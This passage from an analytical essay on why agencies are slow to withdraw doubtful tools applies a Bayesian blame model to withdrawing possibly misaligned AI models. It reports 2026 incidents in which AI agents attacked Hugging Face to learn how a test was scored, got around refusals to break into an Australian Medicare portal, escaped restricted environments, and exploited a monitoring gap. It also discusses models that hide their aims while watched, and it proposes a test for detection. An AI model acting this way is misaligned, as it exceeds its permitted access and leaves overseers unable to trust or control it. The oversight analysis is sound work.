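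The TSA ended the separate program in fiscal 2017 and moved about 2,660 screeners, with $196 million in funding, to ordinary checkpoint work. TSA officials said GAO's recommendation was only one of several reasons, and growing passenger numbers had made those screeners more useful elsewhere. The agency gave up the specialist officers but kept its revised list of signs, so it did not reject the method itself.

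TSA leaders lost their posts in these years over failures that were easier to see. The department reassigned the acting administrator in 2015 after undercover testers reportedly got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The agency replaced its head of security operations in 2016 amid anger over long lines and his bonuses. But nobody appears to have been dismissed for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on behavior detection after the first GAO warning. Hardly anyone notices when an officer watching the line achieves nothing, whereas travelers know whom to blame for a missed flight.

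### Bulk telephone records

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records listed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could start with a suspect's number and trace its contacts. A secret court began authorizing the program in 2006, and the public learned of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

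The Associated Press reported in March 2015 that, in the months before the leak, some NSA managers had circulated a proposal to end the program because its benefits seemed too small for what it cost. The proposal had not reached the director, Keith Alexander, and two former senior officials doubted he would have approved it. After the leak, the agency's leaders defended the program without mentioning this debate. An agency may therefore be least willing to admit doubts about a program once outsiders are attacking it, because agreeing with them would suggest that the agency should have ended the program earlier.

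In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members could read the classified files, reported on the program. It could not identify any threat to the United States where the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali group. He had not been planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the records. The board voted three to two to recommend ending the program, which the majority also considered illegal.

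Officials first claimed that two surveillance programs together had helped against 54 terrorist plots and other events. Alexander later agreed in the Senate that the phone records had been crucial in only one or perhaps two of them. Defenders also said the records could have revealed before September 11 that a hijacker in San Diego was calling a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen. The board's majority answered that the government already had other ways to find this out.

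Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, gave a more persuasive defense. She argued that a preventive program should not have to prove it has already stopped an attack, just as a family does not cancel its fire insurance because the house hasn't burned down. But that argument could justify keeping almost any tool unless someone also estimates how often the tool would help.

Six days before the board's report, President Obama had announced that he would end the program in its existing form. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize it, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection after a six-month transition. The Senate vote was 67–32. The phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could use a court order to obtain those connected to a particular suspect. This substitute probably made the act much easier to vote for, because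 supporters could tell critics that the agency still had access to the records it needed.

The old program stopped on November 28, 2015. Four days later, a couple inspired by Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. An official afraid of being blamed for giving up a security tool would imagine something close to this. In a presidential debate that December, Senator Marco Rubio criticized his rival Ted Cruz for voting to give up a valuable tool. Cruz replied that the new system gave the NSA access to a larger share of calls. No evidence has emerged that the old program would have stopped the attack, and Congress did not bring it back. The criticism did little damage to any one legislator because so many shared responsibility and a substitute was in place.

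The NSA stopped the successor program on its own initiative. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting every record it had collected under the new law, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive and it could not reliably separate these from the rest. More such records arrived later that year, and the agency suspended the program in early 2019.

The oversight board published its findings on this program in February 2020, after the NSA had stopped using it. The program had cost about $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Two of the reports contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those two led the bureau to open an investigation. The board agreed with the decision to stop.

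The NSA had two reasons to suspend the program that an agency with a doubtful AI model would often lack. It had to report each improper record to a court and to Congress as an error, so keeping the program brought steady and traceable blame. The suspension also looked reversible. In 2019 the Trump administration asked Congress to make the program's legal authority permanent in case the NSA wanted to use it again, although the authority lapsed in March 2020. Officials can give up a tool more easily when a successor could turn it back on, which is a good argument for keeping a copy of a withdrawn model.

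### ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects loud bangs and estimates where they came from. Software and then human reviewers at the company, now called SoundThinking, decide whether a sound was gunfire and alert the police, usually within about a minute. Chicago signed a three-year contract worth $33 million in 2018 and used the system in 12 of its 22 police districts.

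In August 2021 the city's inspector general reported on 50,176 alerts from the previous 17 months. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 percent. About 2 percent could be linked to a police stop. Some officers had also cited the number of alerts in an area as a reason for stopping or searching people there, even when they weren't responding to an alert.

The 9.1 percent figure does not mean the other alerts were false. Someone may fire a gun and drive away before the police arrive, leaving nothing officers can find in the dark. SoundThinking claimed 97 percent accuracy, but this depended on police departments reporting the company's mistakes, and a department that found nothing might not report it. The true accuracy rate could be anywhere between the two figures. The inspector general blamed part of the uncertainty on the city's records, which did not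 allow a proper assessment of what the alerts achieved.

Police leaders argued that the system brought help to people when nobody had called 911. Supporters cited a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that it saved about 85 lives a year. If that is right, withdrawing the system would cause a very large mission loss for a city of 2.7 million people. But the estimate depends on whether more victims in areas with microphones would have died without them, which is hard to establish.

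Later research found a harm that investigators would not have noticed by examining individual cases. In a study of Chicago, the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after ShotSpotter arrived in a district, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to the most urgent 911 calls, and officers arrived almost two minutes later. Officers checking alerts could not answer other calls. A woman waiting for help with a violent husband would have had no reason to connect the delay to ShotSpotter. A separate study by criminologists found that police recovered more guns in districts with the system, but it did not find fewer shootings.

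Mayor Lori Lightfoot's administration kept the service after the inspector general's report. During his 2023 campaign for mayor, Brandon Johnson promised to end it, and in February 2024 his administration announced that the service would end in September. The delay kept the microphones on through the summer, when shootings usually peak, and through the Democratic National Convention in August. Johnson may have wanted an orderly transition, but the delay also meant nobody could attribute a violent summer to his decision.

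The police superintendent wanted to keep the system, and so did most of the City Council. A few days before the deadline, the council voted 33–14 to let the superintendent make his own agreement with the company. Johnson let the service end anyway on September 22, 2024.

His opponents held him personally responsible for what happened after the system was shut off. Aldermen publicized cases in which the police reached a victim late because nobody had called 911. CWB Chicago, a crime news site, ran a series called "Brandon's Bodies" about people found shot in areas where the microphones had been. While the system was running, there was no such series about the victims of slow responses to other emergencies, because nobody knew who they were. This is the clearest example of unequal blame in the four cases.

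Shootings in Chicago fell sharply in 2025, the first full year without ShotSpotter. They also fell in many other American cities, including some that kept the system, so the decline does not show that Johnson was right to remove it. The decline probably protected him from worse criticism, because if violence had risen across the country that year, he would have struggled to prove that removing ShotSpotter was not the cause in Chicago.

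### Time to withdrawal, substitutes and decision-makers

The table shows the time from the first major official criticism of each tool to the end of its use. The NSA's successor program has its own row because the agency itself decided to stop using it.

| Tool | Time from doubt to withdrawal | Substitute | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph screening at the Energy Department | Four years until officials narrowed it (2002–2006); never fully withdrawn | Background checks, but no better lie detector | The department, under pressure from senators |
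| Airport behavior detection | About seven years (2010–2017); list of signs kept | Ordinary checkpoint screening | The TSA, after Congress withheld money |
| Bulk telephone records | 22 months (January 2014 to November 2015) | Court-approved requests to phone companies | Congress and the president |
| Successor phone records program | About a year (2018 to early 2019) | Other surveillance powers | The NSA |
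| ShotSpotter in Chicago | About three years (2021–2024) | 911 calls | The mayor |

An official report alone did not end any of these tools quickly. The original phone program and ShotSpotter ended because elected leaders wanted them gone, as with Claude at the Pentagon. Congress had to put pressure on the TSA and the Energy Department, although it had earlier pushed the Energy Department to test more people. Only the NSA gave up a tool without an order or a threat from above, and by then the tool was causing legal violations and producing very little intelligence.

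Substitutes seem to have helped, but they don't explain the differences in timing. Chicago had 911 calls throughout the three years, and checkpoint screeners were already working beside the behavior detection officers in 2010. The election of a mayor who had promised to end the contract mattered more in Chicago. The phone records law is better evidence that substitutes help, because the law itself provided one, which weakened its opponents' case after San Bernardino.

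Fear of blame is only one possible reason for the delays. The TSA had thousands of employees whose jobs depended on behavior detection, the Energy Department thought the law required it to keep the polygraph, and many officials believed their tools worked. Agencies also need time to change regulations and contracts. The Energy Department's remark about seeming to relax controls is unusual because officials rarely put such a motive in writing.

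These four cases became well known because people disputed them, so they are not a fair sample. They leave out tools that agencies quietly dropped after a bad test and tools that no outsider ever reviewed. Agencies might withdraw doubtful tools faster than these cases suggest, or much more slowly.

Reviewers mostly doubted these tools because they seemed ineffective or intrusive. A misaligned AI model, by contrast, might do most of its work very well while acting against the people who use it. Withdrawing it could harm the mission much more than withdrawing a tool that achieves little, which would make officials more reluctant to do so. But they might also move faster than the TSA did if they believed the model could turn against them.

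Auditors could also measure what they doubted about these tools by counting arrests, intelligence reports and crime scenes with evidence of gunfire, yet agencies still kept the tools for years. Auditors could not learn an AI model's aims from a similar count.

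## What evidence of misalignment would lead an agency to act

An agency can gather evidence about a model's aims even though auditors cannot count them. In the earlier example, the public's withdrawal threshold was 1 percent and the official's was 40 percent. Reaching the official's threshold took evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 133. An official with that threshold would act before a disaster only if someone could produce evidence that strong in time.

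### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often misaligned and sound models produce each kind. The last column starts from 0.5 percent and accounts for only the evidence in that row.

| Evidence | How an official can discount it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
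| A general argument that nobody can verify the model | It applies to every frontier model | 1 | 0.5% |
| One unexplained fault in the agency's own use | Sound models make mistakes too | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| Misconduct by another model from the same developer | The agency uses a different model | 2 | 1% |
| A bad result in a test | The testers set up an artificial situation | 5 | 2.5% |
| Misconduct by the same model elsewhere | The other user gave it more access or fewer safeguards | 20 | 9% |
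| Proven sabotage of the agency's work | A hacker may have tampered with the model | 10,000 | 98% |

The general argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it is equally true of sound and misaligned models, but it can still change the starting estimate. An official who came to believe that 5 percent of frontier models were dangerously misaligned would need further evidence with a ratio of only about 13 to reach 40 percent. That belief would count equally against a replacement model, so it is a better reason to return work to people than to change suppliers.

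A single fault in the agency's own use of a model is weak evidence of misalignment, even if the consequences are terrible, because an official who blames an ordinary bug will usually be right. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited a US strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian elementary school as an example of AI misuse. This was an allegation, and their letter asked the White House for information. Even if a chatbot did give faulty advice before the strike, an aligned model with an old map could make the same error as a misaligned one.

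Misconduct by another model from the same developer deserves somewhat more weight, because a company tends to reuse its data and training methods, so a flaw may carry over. The official can answer that the developer has since fixed the problem. This evidence also does little to help the agency decide which supplier to drop if competitors have had similar problems.

The ratio of 5 for a bad test result assumes that half of misaligned models and 10 percent of sound ones fail the test. If only 1 percent of sound models failed, the ratio would be 50. An official can fairly ask whether the testers pushed the model until it did something wrong, and whether the failure came from the model's aims or from carelessness.

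When the same model misbehaves for another customer, nobody can say that the situation was staged, but the official can still say that the other customer had removed the safeguards. The strength of this objection depends on what the safeguards do. If they only block certain actions, a copy without them shows how the agency's own model would act if nothing stopped it. If the developer created them by further training, the two copies may differ in more than which actions are blocked, and the ratio falls toward 2.

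Sabotage would be close to conclusive evidence of misalignment if investigators could show that the model had altered reports and hidden the changes, and could rule out a careless user. An official might still suspect that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the model, but would have to stop using it in that case too. By the time investigators had this evidence, the model would have done some harm, though possibly not much.

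An official's estimate could reach 40 percent without proof of sabotage. Misconduct by a related model, a bad test result and misconduct by the same model elsewhere have a combined likelihood ratio of 200 if they are independent, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 50 percent. They may not be independent, because a single habit, such as breaking rules to finish a task, could produce all three. If their combined ratio were only 30, the estimate would rise to 13 percent.

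Public evidence can also lower the official's threshold. Once newspapers have reported a model's misconduct, staff are more likely to notice harm and investigators are more likely to suspect the model. Suppose the chance that anyone notices the harm rises from 40 to 80 percent and the chance of tracing it to the model rises from 25 to 50 percent. The official's share of the blame for keeping the model, *k*, then rises from 0.02 to 0.08, and the threshold falls from 40 to 10 percent. Evidence with a ratio of 30 would be enough to reach the lower threshold.

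### Why a clean record says little

Officials who want to keep a model can often point to a year or two of good service. Suppose 99 percent of sound models would go a year without visible misconduct, and so would 95 percent of misaligned ones, because they behave well while people are watching. A clean year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 (0.95 divided by 0.99), so it lowers the estimated probability that the model is misaligned only from 0.5 to 0.48 percent.

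If only half of misaligned models kept a clean record for the year, the estimate would fall to about 0.25 percent. A clean record is therefore some reassurance that a model won't misbehave openly, but almost none that it isn't hiding its aims or waiting for a better opportunity. A second clean year adds even less, since a model that concealed its aims for one year could probably do so for another.

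A record can also look clean because nobody checked. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system, and the agency that ran the system found out 12 weeks later, when the company told it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on August 26 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack was "still the most severe event we've seen," according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*.

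The attack is evidence that the agents would go far beyond their instructions to do well on a test. It is weaker evidence of a lasting aim, because the same agents might have behaved acceptably on a different task. Either fault could be dangerous for an agency, because a model that breaks into other people's systems to improve its score might also falsify a report to please an analyst.

The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, local time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no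 evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met repeated refusals and "found a way around those blocks," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after searching billions of past test and training runs. The company didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first read the email about 36 hours later, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese complained about the company's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

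If the agent had been altering intelligence reports instead of reading health statistics, it could have continued for those 12 weeks. An agency could set a deadline for such warnings in its contracts and name an official to receive them, but this would help only with misconduct the developer had found.

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. They took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. An agent also reached government data using access credentials it had found. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays a New York Times report, says this happened at the Census Bureau, while the Los Angeles Times says it happened at the Department of Education. Both report that the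 agents obtained only public data.

Transluce, an AI evaluation firm, said an agent apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this and said none of the incidents it had confirmed was a breach. By October, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

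In 2026 tests, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet, according to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents were following orders, so the result shows what they can do but is almost no evidence of their aims. It also shows that a misaligned model with similar skills could do more harm than its operators expected, which is a reason to raise D, the possible harm, more than p, the probability of misalignment.

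METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They did not report that any agent had used it. But an official who relies on clean activity logs is assuming that the logs are complete, and that assumption was unsafe at a leading developer for at least part of the year.

### What governments did as customers

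The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on August 31, about seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and five days after METR published its findings about the attack.

The launch was not a reaction to the incidents. OpenAI had announced it on February 9, months before any of them, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June the plan was to start in early July, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). The reason for the delay is unclear. The attack began on July 11, around or after the planned date, so it probably did not cause the first part of the delay, though it may have lengthened the rest. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT after "months of security testing," according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Impact Level 5, the clearance Vincent describes, is about data security, so a model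 could meet it and still have aims of its own.

No US or Australian agency appears to have publicly suspended a model because of these incidents. An agency might have restricted one quietly, especially on a classified network, and outsiders would probably not know.

The announcements governments made were mostly about their own websites. The SEC said it knew of no unauthorized access to non-public information, and the Education Department said it had found no effect on its website or databases. Both agencies addressed whether an agent had damaged them, but not whether they should trust the developer's models with their own work.

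Australia reacted more strongly, though none of the following steps was a suspension. It set up a task force and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency. It also told departments to urgently review outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. Albanese's government expects to propose an AI safety law in 2027. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologized and promised its own Australian task force.

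In the released messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to. This is weak evidence that officials were thinking about publicity. It does not show that they would accept more risk to avoid embarrassment, and there are good reasons to want a system repaired before attackers read about its weaknesses.

Agencies could not easily have overlooked the evidence of problems with Grok. In February, more than 30 civic and public interest groups told the Office of Management and Budget that Grok had "persistent and escalating failures related to accuracy, neutrality, and safety." FedScoop reports that the model kept spreading through the federal government anyway, including to the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services. Most of the groups' complaints were about offensive or false content, which is a fault but not necessarily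 a sign that a model has hidden aims.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI responded to the incidents more forcefully than its government customers did. It halted development of its models after the Hugging Face attack became public, and again in September. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

News reports differ on what led to the September pause. The Los Angeles Times connects it with the disclosure about US government websites a few hours earlier. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The dates support the Reuters account. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, so the pause began around September 20, five days before OpenAI's disclosure about the government sites. OpenAI may have decided to announce both at the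 same time.

One escape by a research model was therefore enough for OpenAI to stop work on its most capable models. The company had less to lose by stopping than an agency would. An 11-day pause delays future products, while a general who loses a working model mid-campaign may lose soldiers. OpenAI was also likely to be blamed for keeping its agents running, because earlier attacks had been traced to it and lawmakers were already pressing it to slow down. In the decision model, its *k* was much higher than that of an official whose model might be causing harm that nobody notices.

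The company also had records of billions of runs that it could search for misconduct, whereas a customer usually sees only its own use of a model. A developer may therefore find strong evidence long before an agency does.

The pauses are less reassuring about how misalignment would be handled. OpenAI used the September pause mainly to close escape routes and improve monitoring and shutdown systems. These measures limit the harm a misaligned model could do but do not change its aims. OpenAI also decided for itself when the work was good enough. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes for the weaknesses they had found.

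Even so, an agency could copy part of this approach. It could cut a model off from outside networks for 11 days while specialists examined what it had been doing, and let staff keep using it to summarize documents. Evidence with a ratio of 5 might be enough for an official to accept such a short restriction, because the mission would lose little and the end date would be known in advance.

### Did agencies ignore strong evidence or set aside weak evidence?

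People who think unequal blame keeps doubtful models in service could see 2026 as confirmation. A developer's agents attacked a company and broke into a government portal, and its military customer added users. Few officials would have found it easy to object, because suspending ChatGPT would have gone against both President Trump, who told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes," and the Pentagon's leaders, who had ordered faster deployment.

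The removal of Claude makes this interpretation more plausible. The Pentagon gave up Claude even though the main technical argument against it applied equally to its rivals and so had a likelihood ratio of 1. It went ahead with ChatGPT after an attack whose likelihood ratio was presumably above 1. The strength of the technical evidence cannot explain why the department treated the two companies differently, and its leaders' preferences are a better explanation.

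However, there is a good case that officials who kept ChatGPT were right to treat the incidents as misconduct by a different model. CNA reports that the model behind the Medicare breach bypassed safeguards during training, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, says that the activity on US sites took place during testing. According to Information Age, the agent in the Australian case was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agents could also act on the internet, whereas the military's version of ChatGPT was a chat assistant that worked with files.

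A rough calculation supports them. If the incidents had a likelihood ratio of 3 for the version on GenAI.mil, somewhat more than for an unrelated model from the same developer, they would raise the estimated chance that it is misaligned from 0.5 to about 1.5 percent. If the substitute were Gemini, with a 0.5 percent chance of being misaligned, and the mission loss from switching were 1 percent of the possible harm, the public's threshold for switching would also be 1.5 percent. The arguments for and against switching would then be almost equally strong, even without any distortion from blame. Hindustan Times reports that agents developed by Google, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in incidents too, which would raise the estimate for Gemini and make a switch less worthwhile.

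The case for keeping ChatGPT is weaker on Maven, where it also runs, because a misaligned model could do far more harm by altering target information than by drafting travel forms. If the possible harm were ten times as great and the mission loss only twice as great, L/D would fall to 0.2 percent and the threshold to 0.7 percent. An estimate of 1.5 percent would then justify a change, provided the incidents were equally good evidence about the version on Maven. The Pentagon has not published enough about that version for outsiders to judge whether they are.

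The weakness of the evidence is probably enough to explain why there was no suspension on GenAI.mil. It does not explain as well why agencies said so little about whether the models they use were related to the ones that misbehaved. A careful customer would have asked OpenAI which of its products shared a base model with the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and whether the safeguards had changed that model's behavior or only blocked some of its actions. Nothing public appears to show whether the Pentagon asked these questions and was satisfied with the answers, or discounted the evidence without finding out how strong it was.

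*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems. The warning proved justified within weeks, but it concerned attacks from outside. An agency can take that danger seriously and repair its websites without examining the model its own analysts use.

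### Evidence an agency could collect before a disaster

An intelligence agency could test a model for misconduct itself, without waiting for a developer or a newspaper to report it, by adding invented messages to the real ones the model sorts. Half of the invented messages might contain news that would lead a reader to check or replace the model, while the other half would be equally important but unrelated to the model. A sound model should miss about the same number of each kind.

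Suppose the model leaves out 12 of 200 test messages that threaten its position and only 2 of 200 others. If half of misaligned models would show a gap that large, and only 1 in 200 sound models would do so by chance, the result is 100 times as likely from a misaligned model. The estimated probability that the model is misaligned would rise from 0.5 to about 33 percent, even if no one knew of a real message it had concealed.

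Officials would rightly look for an innocent explanation. The messages about replacing the model might resemble advertisements for software, which even a sound model would leave out. If 2 percent of sound models made that mistake, the ratio would be no higher than 25, and the estimate would be about 11 percent. Repeating the test with the same kind of message would rule out chance but not this explanation. To test that explanation, a second team would have to write messages in a different style. If the gap remained, the ratio would rise again.

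A capable model might recognize the invented messages and pass all of them on, so a good result would be little better as evidence than any other clean record. The test is useful mainly because a bad result would be hard to dismiss. It would come from the agency's own copy doing its normal work, so an official could not say that the developer had tested a different model or that another customer had removed the safeguards.

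At 11 percent, the public in the example would already be much better off without the model, but an official with a threshold of 40 percent would keep it. That official could still have analysts read the real messages on the affected subjects for a few weeks, until the second team had its results.
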